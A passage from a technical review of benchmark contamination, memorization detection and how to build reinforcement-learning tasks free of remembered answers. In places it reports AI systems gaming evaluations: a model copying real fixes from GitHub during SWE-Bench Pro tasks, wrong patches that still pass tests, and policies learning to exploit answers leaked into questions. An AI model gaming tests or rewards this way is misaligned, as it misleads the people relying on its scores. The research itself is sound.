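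Other developers still use the benchmark but filter it. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screens SWE-bench Verified and two related sets for signs of memorization and excludes the flagged problems from its main scores. The same paper compares successful solutions to its own tasks with the real patches and finds them too different to have been recalled word for word. This check would miss a model that remembered the idea of a fix but wrote its own code.

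### Disguising the repository

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed how SWE-bench Verified tasks look to try to measure how much a model benefits from familiarity with them. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files and rewrote code near the bug without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might be renamed `LedgerSuite`. Software translated the model's commands and final patch back into the original names, so the original tests could still grade the result.

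| Model | Original repository | Disguised repository |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks only) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The 300 Gemini tasks were those with the strongest signs of leakage, which may be why its drop is the largest. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered them by at most 2.

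The disguise could simply have made the tasks harder. To check, Chen, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 17.27% both with and without the disguise. This is some evidence that the disguise doesn't add difficulty, but the test is not very sensitive. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportional loss here would have meant only four or five fewer tasks solved.

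Even if the disguise is fair, it removes the old names that a model relies on both to remember a fix and to use its general knowledge of Django, which any experienced Django developer also has. Two of the models used more than 80% of their extra steps to explore the repository rather than to edit or test. In one Django task, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch. Much of the loss seems to have come from having to find things again. Both kinds of knowledge are of limited use to a policy that will later work on other projects, but only the memory of the fix gives away the answer.

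### Older evidence from programming contests

Contest websites regularly release new problems, so researchers can compare a model's results on problems released before and after its knowledge cutoff. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, did this for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub.

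For problems from the contest site Codeforces released before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of that count raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test by 4.5%, after allowing for difficulty. The count had no effect for later problems. If popular problems were merely easier in some way that the difficulty ratings missed, popularity should also have predicted success on the later problems.

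Roberts and colleagues found a larger effect, 47.8%, on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing a program. They asked for only the answer, without code, so memory was often the only practical way to succeed. Neither model solved any of the 70 or so puzzles from after the cutoff. This fits memorization, but with no successes on the later puzzles, popularity could not have predicted success there.

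*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024) collected 511 dated problems from three contest sites. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the problems LeetCode published in May 2023 but almost none of those from September, the month the model was released. Other models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3, showed no comparable drop, so the problems had not suddenly become harder. DeepSeek's results on AtCoder, another of the sites, stayed fairly steady, which suggests that its training data included LeetCode's problems in particular.

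How much a model's success rate drops after the cutoff can also depend on the programming language. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the older Java problems but 32.8% of the newer ones, and its success rate in Scala dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in public code, its success rate was low on both older and newer problems. This pattern is consistent with GPT-4o having memorized solutions to older Java and Scala problems, although its low success rates in OCaml and Haskell also had little room to fall.

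### Fresh tasks and current scores

Repository benchmarks have adopted the same idea. SWE-rebench regularly tests models on recent GitHub tasks, and in its December 2025 round Gemini 3 Flash solved 57.6%. The February 2026 round had 57 tasks, and AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* gives Claude Opus 4.6 the top score of 65.3%. That is about 15 points below the best result on SWE-bench Verified at the time. The whole gap can't be attributed to memorization because, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, switching to a newer benchmark also changes the tasks. In addition, a single score based on 57 tasks has a margin of error of around 12 points.

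OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. When it probed models on that benchmark, it found fewer and milder signs of memorization, and no model produced a complete patch word for word. Models have since come close to solving all of that benchmark too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 that remain. Scores for the 11 systems tested ranged from 87.2% to 99.4%, and from 52.9% to 98.0% on 51 especially hard tasks.

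Before the repairs, one leading model had copied the real fix from GitHub while working on 351 of the tasks it solved. It solved only 237 of those tasks once Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub. In V2, an agent can reach only the model over the network, and the history in its copy of the repository no longer contains the fix. These measures stop a model from looking up the answer, but they cannot remove a fix that it has already memorized. OpenAI also plans more privately written tests, which would address both lookup and memorization.

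### Rewarding similarity to the real patch

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, turned GitHub's history into training tasks. From 4.6 million repositories they assembled about 11 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project together with their discussion, and selected those that fixed a reported bug. The policy, Llama-3.3-70B, receives the bug report and the full text of the relevant files, including some that need no change. It writes 16 answers per task, and GRPO compares their rewards:

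R = −1 if the format is wrong

R = similarity(policy's patch, real patch) otherwise

A standard Python tool computes the similarity by finding matching stretches of text. The score is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two patches, so identical patches score 1. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues used this score instead of running tests because testing so many old projects would require rebuilding each one's software environment.

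However, a correct patch loses reward if it is written differently from the developers' patch. Suppose that 15 of the 16 answers fix the bug differently and score 0.5, and one reproduces the developers' patch from memory and scores 1. The recalled patch gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26, although all 16 work. The misplaced lines that GPT-5.2 recalled for Django would also score well under this reward, even though they break some logins.

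SWE-RL excluded every repository used in SWE-bench from its training data, which protects the test score but does not remove patches from other projects that the policy already knows. The data run from January 2015 to August 2024, and all but the last eight months fall before Llama 3.3's stated knowledge cutoff.

The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, but it generated 500 patches per task and submitted the highest-ranked one. It also improved on five other kinds of task, including mathematics, while a version trained to imitate worked solutions got worse on average. Remembered patches would not obviously help with mathematics, so the training probably taught something more general. *Satori-SWE* (2025) reports less favorable results for the text-matching reward, which reduced syntax errors but did not improve reasoning. A reward from a model trained to judge patches worked better.

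### Rewarding patches that pass the tests

Other projects do run the tests. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSWE rewards only verified task completion and that Qwen3-Coder trained in 20,000 parallel environments. When tests determine the reward, all 16 working patches in the example earn the same amount, so none has an advantage, even if the model recalled it from memory.

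Training still rewards recall whenever reasoned patches fail. If 15 attempts miss the bug and one recalled patch passes, the recalled patch again gets +3.87. Flawed tests can cause this even on easy bugs, because a patch using the recalled name `get_annotation` passes while an equally good function under another name fails. Repairing such tasks therefore helps with contamination as well as fairness. Dan and colleagues repaired 119 tasks with unstated requirements, mostly by adding a short statement of what the tests expect, and discarded another 22.

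A model can also pass tests without remembering the solution or reasoning its way to one, so a high reward on a contaminated task doesn't prove that the reward came from memory. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes an analysis by Aleithan and colleagues of 251 patches from a GPT-4 system on SWE-bench. In 32.67% of cases, the bug report already contained the complete solution, and 12.75% of the patches were wrong but passed the tests.

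Precautions against contamination in this field mostly protect the evaluation. The SWE-rebench project, for instance, also offers more than 21,000 tasks for training, but it promises decontamination for its leaderboard. Chen, Yang and colleagues' disguise could be useful in training, since the original tests still work and each attempt could use different names, but a policy might still recognize a bug from its description.

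## Testing whether the policy has already seen a document

Task builders can also try to find the documents the policy remembers and leave them out before training. Which tests they can use depends on whether they have access to the policy's training data, its token probabilities, its weights or only its answers. Most of these tests come from research on privacy, copyright and benchmark contamination. That research measures how well a test detects text the model has seen, not whether removing such text improves training.

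### Searching the training data

A builder who has the training corpus can search it directly for the withheld document. The usual method compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a recent version. The developers indexed every run of eight tokens in their benchmark questions and looked for the same runs in each training document. They gave more weight to overlaps in rare wording than to overlaps in common phrases, and they required closer matches for short questions than for long ones. They then deleted the documents that matched.

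Developers search this way to protect their tests. Someone building a withheld-document task needs to search the policy's pretraining data for the training tasks, but usually can't because most developers, including Qwen's, keep that data private.

The method also misses paraphrases, as *K2-Horizon* acknowledges. Suppose Peter tells Carl in the hidden chapter that his son is missing, and a study guide contains the sentence "Carl learns from Peter that the boy has disappeared". The guide reveals the event but shares no eight-token run with the novel.

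Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much the standard filters miss. They searched 260 gigabytes of the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates" of test problems, which are texts with different wording from which a model can learn enough to solve the problem. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set. They then ran published filters on the confirmed duplicates. For CodeForces, the best filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the filters together removed 0.6%.

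Spiesberger and colleagues found the duplicates using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Computing them took about two days on eight high-end processors. A language model then judged the closest pairs. It recognized at least 96% of the pairs that the researchers had labelled equivalent or exact, but it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training text covered the test problem only as part of something else.

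A semantic duplicate is weaker evidence of a spoiled task than an exact copy, because the policy may have learned a generally useful skill from it. One MBPP exercise, for example, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will include such a function.

Translations are also hard to detect. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that n-gram search and ordinary embeddings miss them, and that only multilingual embedding models find them. This matters more now that developers translate pretraining text in bulk. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) is a corpus translated across 36 languages, and its makers did not decontaminate the released version.

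Loosening the search produces false matches. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports removing 17.4% of one multilingual dataset because it matched the model's benchmarks, but most of the matches were false. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) examined a sample of the items that embedding filters had removed from reinforcement learning data. Of the sampled removals, 20% were mistakes at a similarity threshold of 0.95 and 25% at the stricter threshold of 0.98. Having a language model judge each doubtful pair worked better than any single threshold.

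Decontamination can miss even exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had decontaminated its data and reported scores on ZebraLogic. It has since corrected the problem.

For a novel, a builder could also search for the title together with the characters' names to find reviews and study guides. A person or a model would then have to read them to check whether they reveal the hidden chapter.

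### Scoring the text by its token probabilities

A builder without access to the training corpus can measure how well the policy predicts the document. This is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a text was in a model's training data. The test computes a score for the text and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score is perplexity. If it is unusually low, the model may have been trained on the text, but perplexity is also low for simple or formulaic text.

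Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the tokens that the model finds most surprising. An unfamiliar text usually has a few words that the model did not expect at all, and a familiar one has fewer. Their score, Min-K%, is

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(token | all tokens before it)

where the sum covers only the least probable k% of the tokens in text x, and E is the number of those tokens. They found that k = 20 worked best.

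In a sentence of ten tokens, the model might give eight of them a probability of 0.5 each, but a character's name 0.02 and an odd verb 0.01. With k = 20, the score averages the log-probabilities of only the last two, which gives (ln 0.02 + ln 0.01)/2 = −4.26. If the model had trained on the novel, the two might get 0.2 and 0.1, for a score of −1.96. A threshold of −3 would separate the two cases. The difference in perplexity is smaller (4.1 against 2.6) because perplexity also includes the eight ordinary tokens, whose probabilities are the same in both cases.

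Researchers usually grade such tests by AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Min-K% averaged 0.72 on WikiMIA, a test set that Shi and colleagues built from Wikipedia articles about events. It reached 0.88 on 512-word book excerpts with GPT-3.

In both test sets, however, the unseen texts were newer than the seen ones. The unseen Wikipedia articles dated from 2023 or later and the seen ones from before 2017. The unseen books first came out in 2023, and the seen ones were books that ChatGPT was already known to have memorized.

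Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, removed the difference in dates by testing the Pythia models on texts from their public training data and on texts from the same sources that the data's creators had held out at random. Five methods, including perplexity and Min-K%, stayed below an AUC of 0.6 on everything except code from GitHub, where the best result was about 0.72. On Wikipedia, Min-K% scored 0.517 with the largest model. When Duan and colleagues replaced the held-out articles with ones written from August 2023 onward, its score rose to 0.719, almost exactly Shi and colleagues' average. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reports the same drop, from about 0.7 to about 0.5. Much of Min-K%'s earlier success evidently came from detecting the age of the text.

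A test with an AUC below 0.6 is of little use for cleaning a pool of tasks. If the scores of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.58 that wrongly flags 10% of the unseen documents will catch only about 16% of the seen ones.

Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results. First, a model is typically trained on most of its pretraining data only about once, which leaves a faint trace. Detection improved when models were trained on the same data more times. Second, unseen texts share a lot of wording with seen ones. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data, compared with about 14% in the newer articles.

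A famous novel should be easier to detect than these results imply. Its text recurs in the training data, and a chapter is much longer than the excerpts of up to 200 words that Duan and colleagues used. Shi and colleagues found that detection improved with length. An obscure paper that appeared once in the training data is closer to what Duan and colleagues tested.

Small edits also defeat these tests. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with similar ones, a far smaller change than summarizing a novel. Two of the methods then flagged only 2% to 8% of the edited texts as seen, at thresholds that wrongly flagged 10% of unseen texts. The edited training texts therefore looked less familiar than texts the model had never read.

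Min-K% also tends to flag unseen texts made up of common words, as *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out. A later version, Min-K%++, corrects for this by comparing each token's log-probability with the average over all possible next tokens. But the problem is not solved. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% averaged 0.56 to 0.62 on original texts, depending on length, and 0.53 to 0.58 on paraphrases. Min-K%++ was no better overall.

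### Testing a whole collection by its order

Many tasks come from a published collection, such as a file of mathematics problems. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether a model has seen such a file. If the order of the problems is arbitrary, a model that has memorized the file will assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders, while a model that has never seen the file should not.

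The test needs the file and the model's log-probabilities. It splits the file into groups of neighbouring problems and computes for each group

s = log P(group in published order) − average log P(group in shuffled order)

If a group has a log-probability of −900 in the published order and an average of −912 when shuffled, s is the difference, 12. A standard statistical test then checks whether the average s across all groups is above zero. Its p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the model had not seen the file.

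Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. Their contamination test did not detect the three sets that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For sets that appeared ten times or more, the p-values were below one in ten billion. The test became fairly reliable at about four copies.

Unlike Min-K%, this test limits the rate of false alarms, but only if the order is arbitrary. It is useless for the chapters of a novel, which have a natural order. Some benchmark files have one too, and Oren and colleagues left out 14 of the MMLU exam's files because the test flagged them even in models that could not have seen them.

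*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to models with about 7 billion parameters on multilingual benchmarks and found signs of contamination in all but one, whereas Oren and colleagues had found little in the models they audited. The same problem may explain part of the *MEGAVERSE* result. One of the flagged benchmarks, XQUAD, lists several questions in a row about the same passage, so a model could assign a higher probability to the published order without having been trained on the file.

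A positive result gives a task builder good reason to distrust the whole collection, but it doesn't identify which problems the policy can recall. If the result is negative, the policy may still have seen the problems individually, in another order or in different words.

### Reasoning training can hide the evidence

Many policies have had reinforcement learning before a task builder gets them, which can weaken tests based on token probabilities. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked answers to half the questions in six benchmarks, mixed with other data. A detector based on the model's average log-probability separated these questions from the other half with an AUC of 0.75. After a short run of GRPO on unrelated questions, the AUC fell to 0.61, and after 156 steps it was close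 to 0.5.

After GRPO, the model still led a clean model with the same GRPO training by 5.0 percentage points, down from 8.8 before GRPO, so it had not simply forgotten the answers. GRPO reduced this lead much less than it reduced the evidence of contamination. Wang, Li and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but that figure compares the model after GRPO with a clean model that had no GRPO.

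Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the drop in the detector's AUC to clipping, a part of GRPO that may also help explain the effect of random rewards on Qwen. In their analysis, clipping makes the model more confident in its typical correct answers, especially on questions it has not seen, where it was less confident to begin with. This reduces the difference in confidence between seen and unseen questions. When they removed clipping, GRPO lowered the AUC by only about 0.02.

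They planted the answers during fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning hides text memorized during pretraining equally well. Still, a builder who has an earlier version of the policy, ideally the base model, should run these tests on that version.

### Detecting tasks from earlier reinforcement learning

A policy may also have seen a task during an earlier round of reinforcement learning. Because that training rewards answers without making the model imitate a text, the document may not have low perplexity afterward. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead look for signs that the model has settled into one way of solving a problem, which they expect if it was rewarded for solving that problem.

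Their test, Self-Critique, has the model answer a question, always choosing the most probable token. It then shows the model its own answer and asks for a different solution. For each token in both answers, it records the entropy, a measure of how undecided the model was:

H = −Σ p × log p

where the sum runs over all the possible next tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, H is 0.06. If both have 0.5, it is 0.69. The final score is

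score = cos(E₁, E₂) × (length of shorter answer / length of longer answer)

where E₁ and E₂ are the two lists of entropies and cos measures how similar their patterns are. A high score means that the model hesitated in the same places both times, as if it could not leave its first path.

Tao and colleagues added half of each of four problem sets to the reinforcement learning data of two models and tested whether Self-Critique could identify the added half. Its average AUC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, while Min-K% scored 0.49 and 0.42, respectively. Two of the sets were the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with 30 problems each, so an AUC of 0.72 on either has a margin of error of nearly 0.2. The AUCs on the two sets of logic puzzles were between 0.63 and 0.67.

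The method works almost as well with only the three most probable tokens at each step, which some commercial interfaces provide. It works less well on problems that were also in the model's pretraining data. In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, detection improved sharply when Tao and colleagues kept only the problems with the weakest signs of pretraining contamination. A builder worried about contamination from both pretraining and later training can use the method to supplement the other tests, but not to replace them.

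### Asking the policy to continue the text

If the builder can see only the policy's answers, the most direct test is to give the policy the beginning of the document and compare its continuation with the real one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this with the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a less strict version, which samples many continuations and measures how many of the real ending's n-grams they contain.

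A long exact match is strong evidence that the policy has seen the document, because a model is very unlikely to produce a distinctive paragraph by chance. A policy that fails to reproduce the text, as the post-trained Qwen3 did, may still have learned the gist, so a failure is only weak evidence that it hasn't seen the document.

### Asking closed-book questions

A closed-book probe tests whether the policy remembers the gist of a document. The builder asks for the hidden content without providing the evidence the policy would need to infer it. For a novel, the builder could give the title and chapter number and ask what happens to a certain character. For a forecasting question, the builder leaves out the news articles. For a research plan, the builder names the paper and asks for the main features of its method, then grades the answer with the same rubric as in training.

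Shi and colleagues ran something close to this on a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They had GPT-4 write 1,000 questions about the series, used Min-K% to pick 103 on which the forgetting might have failed, and sampled 20 answers to each. The model still correctly named Hagrid's giant spider, Aragog. Asked what guards the vaults at Gringotts Bank, it correctly answered a dragon, but placed the bank in "the Harry Roper series by T.L. Knighton". The training had evidently damaged its memory of the story less than its memory of where the story came from.

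These answers also show the main weakness of closed-book probes, which is that a right answer is evidence of memory only to the extent that a model without the memory would have got it wrong. Nobody would guess the name Aragog, but another question asks which magical creature guards treasure, and anyone who has read a little fantasy would say a dragon.

### Training a copy to bring out the text

A builder who has the policy's weights can also train a copy to reproduce the document. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) call this an active data reconstruction attack, or ADRA, in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*. ADRA gives the copy roughly the first half of each candidate text, samples continuations and uses GRPO to reward those that resemble the hidden half. One measure of resemblance is the share of distinct tokens in the hidden half that also appear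 in the continuation. After training, ADRA samples new continuations and scores each candidate by how closely they resemble the hidden half.

If the reward came only from the true ending, the copy might learn the endings during the test itself. To limit this, ADRA compares each continuation with the true ending and with several endings from other texts, and rewards the best match. A variant, ADRA+, gives the true ending more weight when a test such as Min-K% already suggests that the model has seen the text:

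r = p × (best match, true ending included) + (1 − p) × (best match among the other endings)

where p is the estimated probability that the text was in the training data.

| Texts | Difference between seen and unseen | ADRA+ | Sampling without training | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Older and newer | 0.784 | 0.736 | 0.633 |
| Wikipedia articles | Older and newer versions | 0.606 | 0.543 | 0.454 |
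| Research preprints | Older and newer | 0.924 | 0.815 | 0.644 |
| AIME problems | 2021–2024 and 2025 | 0.859 | 0.727 | 0.758 |
| Olympiad problems | Random | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.532 |

ADRA+ beats both other methods in every row, but in four of the five rows the date could account for some of the AUC. The olympiad problems are the cleanest comparison, because Yin and colleagues divided them at random and fine-tuned the model on one part. On these problems, a much simpler method reached 0.703 by subtracting the text's loss under a related model without this fine-tuning. ADRA+ was still clearly ahead of it on paraphrased problems (0.685 against 0.601), and it doesn't need a second model, which a builder may not have.

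ADRA is itself a withheld-document task, so we can also learn about withheld-document training from this experiment. On the AIME problems, detection got better as the reinforcement learning went on, which means the copy improved more at reproducing the seen texts than the unseen ones. Rewarding agreement with a hidden text can therefore bring out memories that sampling alone does not. However, the AIME problems had been planted by fine-tuning, and memories from fine-tuning are probably fresher than those from pretraining.

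### A worked screening rule

Closed-book questions are probably the most practical way to screen a large pool of tasks, because they need only the policy's answers and can detect whether it remembers the gist of a document. The builder asks each question 32 times and counts the right answers. The builder also asks similar questions about documents the policy cannot have seen, to measure how often guessing works. If guessing works 10% of the time, it would give about three right answers in 32, and eight or more only 1.2% of the time, so the builder drops every task with at least eight right answers.

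The table applies this rule to an invented pool of 1,000 tasks.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Right answers, closed-book | Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen, hard to guess | 600 | 10% | 7 | 593 |
| Unseen, easy to guess | 150 | 50% | 150 | 0 |
| Seen, readily recalled | 150 | 60% | 150 | 0 |
| Seen, not yet recalled | 100 | 10% | 1 | 99 |

The rule drops 308 tasks, and the policy had not seen the documents for about half of them. Among the 692 tasks that remain, the share of seen documents is 14%, down from 25% before the rule was applied.

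In forecasting, dropping the easy tasks distorts the set that remains. Suppose 100 unseen events each had a 90% chance of happening, and about 90 of them happened. A sensible policy would answer yes every time, so a rule that drops questions the policy answers correctly would remove those 90 and keep the ten or so surprises. A policy trained on the surprises would learn to bet against likely events. The builder can avoid this by dropping every question on which the closed-book answers nearly all agree, whether or not they are right, which would remove all 100 events.

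For other tasks, the builder can estimate the guessing rate for each question by asking a model that finished training before the document existed. If the policy and the older model are both right half the time, the question is easy and there is no reason to suspect memorization. An older model is usually worse at guessing, though, so this method will still wrongly flag some tasks as memorized.

Instead of dropping a task, the builder can reduce its weight. If the policy is right in a share c of its closed-book attempts and guessing succeeds in a share g, and if recall is always right, then memory supplies the answer in a share

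m = (c − g) / (1 − g)

of the attempts, and the task could get a weight of 1 − m. With c = 0.6 and g = 0.1, m is 0.56 and the weight 0.44. The weight has to multiply the advantages. If it multiplied the rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel it. Even then, a task that the policy recalls a quarter of the time would keep three quarters of its weight and still favour recall over reasoning, so dropping is safer when there are plenty of tasks.

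No threshold will catch the 99 seen tasks that the policy does not yet recall. Suppose the policy recalls a document once in 128 attempts. The chance that it never recalls the document in 32 attempts is 78%, and a single success would look like a lucky guess. Training on the task for ten passes with 16 answers each gives the policy 160 attempts, which raises the chance of at least one recall to about 71%. Each time the policy recalls the document, the reward makes it more likely to do so again, as in Yang and colleagues' trivia experiments.

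The builder should therefore repeat the screening during training. If the policy's recall has improved so that it is right 40% of the time, the same rule will catch about 97% of such tasks. But by then the policy may have learned the answers from training. Questions about details of the same documents that no training task covers would help show whether the policy remembers the documents or has only learned the answers in training.

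## Training only on events after the knowledge cutoff

A task builder can avoid testing the policy's memory by using only documents whose hidden content became known after the policy's training data ended. Forecasting researchers rely on this date split the most, because every forecasting question has a resolution date, when its outcome became known. The rule also works for novels and papers if the builder uses the date the content first appeared anywhere. For a conference paper, that may be the date of a preprint posted a year earlier.

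### Which date counts

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that developers publish a cutoff date to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has no later information. The stated cutoff may apply only to pretraining, while data from later stages, such as users' preferences between answers, contain newer information. Some developers, including Mistral, state no cutoff for their models.

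In one of Paleka and colleagues' examples, a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 said it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to November 15. The model could have guessed the day, because newspapers were already discussing a possible November meeting in October, so the correct date doesn't prove it had information from after October. But the example does show that a model's denial is weak evidence that it lacks the information.

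The effective cutoff is the date after which a model has learned nothing from a particular source, and it can differ between sources. In LiveCodeBench, for example, a DeepSeek model's success rate fell sharply on newer LeetCode problems but stayed fairly steady on newer AtCoder problems. A builder who knew the effective cutoff for news could safely use some events from before the model's release, but finding that date requires testing the model's memory of each source.

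It is safest to use only events after the release date of the weights, since a model cannot have learned about events that happened after its weights were fixed. The main exception is a hosted model whose operator adds newer facts to its instructions. Paleka and colleagues also suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, but the gap between cutoff and release has been shrinking, so the buffer often ends near the release date.

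Whether a model qualifies for a test can depend on whether the test uses its stated knowledge cutoff or its release date. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on events from March to May 2026 and accepted a model's stated cutoff where one existed. Claude Opus 4.8 qualified because its stated cutoff is January 2026. A rule based on release dates would have excluded it, because Anthropic released it in May, after some of the events had ended.

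### Questions written from the news

For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built the OpenForesight training set from 248,321 articles that five news outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. DeepSeek-v3 wrote three questions from each article, with short answers that are mostly names of people and places. Llama-4-Maverick rejected invalid questions, chose the best one left from each article and rewrote any wording that gave away the answer. Further filters, including one that removed questions resolving before 2024, left 52,183 questions, or 7% of those DeepSeek-v3 wrote. The same process produced a question about who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025 (Yulia Svyrydenko).

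The main policy, Qwen3-8B, sees the question and up to five excerpts from news published at least a month before the resolution date. It gives one answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Its reward is

R = 2 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

R = −q² if the answer is wrong

This reward favours a remembered answer even over a correct forecast, because a correct answer gets more reward when the model is more certain of it. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, one is remembered and correct, with q = 1, and the other seven are forecasts with q = 0.3, of which one is correct. The remembered answer gets a reward of 2, the correct forecast 1.51 and each wrong forecast −0.09. Chandak and colleagues subtract the group's mean but don't divide by its standard deviation, so the advantages are +1.63, +1.14 and −0.46.

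Whether this happened in practice depends on Qwen3's knowledge cutoff, which Alibaba does not state. When Chandak and colleagues asked the models for their cutoff, the most common replies were October 2023 and June 2024, and the models usually treated 2024 events as still to come. But Alibaba released the weights in April 2025, and all the training questions resolve between January 2024 and that month. Under the release-date rule, none of these questions is certain to be new to the policy.

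Chandak and colleagues train only on events up to April 2025, so that none overlap with the test events of May to August 2025. To keep remembered outcomes out of the reward, April 2025 would instead have to be the earliest date for training events. They consider it acceptable that some training questions may concern events before the model's knowledge cutoff.

In a run on 20,000 of the questions, the policy's accuracy on questions from July 2025, whose outcomes it could not have remembered, rose from 19.3% to 22.4%. Training on outcomes that it may have remembered can therefore still help. Llama-3.1-8B, which dates from 2024 and cannot have known the 2025 outcomes, gained about 25 percentage points on the main test. Chandak and colleagues attribute this large gain partly to the model's poor starting performance. To measure how much possibly remembered outcomes weaken training, one could train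 the same policy on equal numbers of questions from before and after its release.

### When the question gives away its answer

OpenForesight includes an experiment on a related problem, questions that reveal their own answers. More than 40% of the questions that Llama-4-Maverick selected contained the answer in their own text, even though the instructions forbade it. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions, on 30,000 questions after removing these leaks, and on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter. Training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, while training on the questions without leaks improved it. The fully filtered set gave better results still, with a third of the data.

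The researchers suggest that the policy learned a shortcut. If the prompt often contains the answer, a policy can earn rewards by picking out a likely name and stating it confidently, which fails on a real forecasting question. A remembered outcome also lets the policy earn rewards without forecasting, so this result is some of the most direct evidence that easy answers can damage training as well as waste it.

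However, the two shortcuts may not be equally harmful, because a policy can try copying from the prompt on any question but may use recall only for events it knows.

### Outcomes learned during training

A date split prevents the policy from learning outcomes in pretraining, but it can still learn them from the training tasks. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. In a second experiment they added 100,000 generated questions. Repeated passes led to severe overfitting, in which the model "learns the future", so they showed it each question only once, in date order.

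Chandak and colleagues trained their model on the same questions five times, and it still improved on later events. One possible reason is that training on a reward doesn't give the model the answer. The model has to produce the right answer before the reward can reinforce it, which happens almost at once for a yes/no question but may never happen for an unfamiliar name.

One training question can also reveal the answer to another. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who won an election and then has to predict who will win the primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but the policy has then always been trained on what happened just before each event, so it learns to forecast only a short way ahead. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order.

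Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 1,265 questions, with every prediction dated after the last training question had resolved. Combining seven samples from their best model gave a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. This split does not ensure that the training questions resolved after the model's pretraining data was collected.

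### Events after the weights came out

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter rule. Its policy is GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, and every training event ended after the model's release.

| | OpenForesight | AlphaBet |
|---|---|---|
| Main policy | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4.5-Air |
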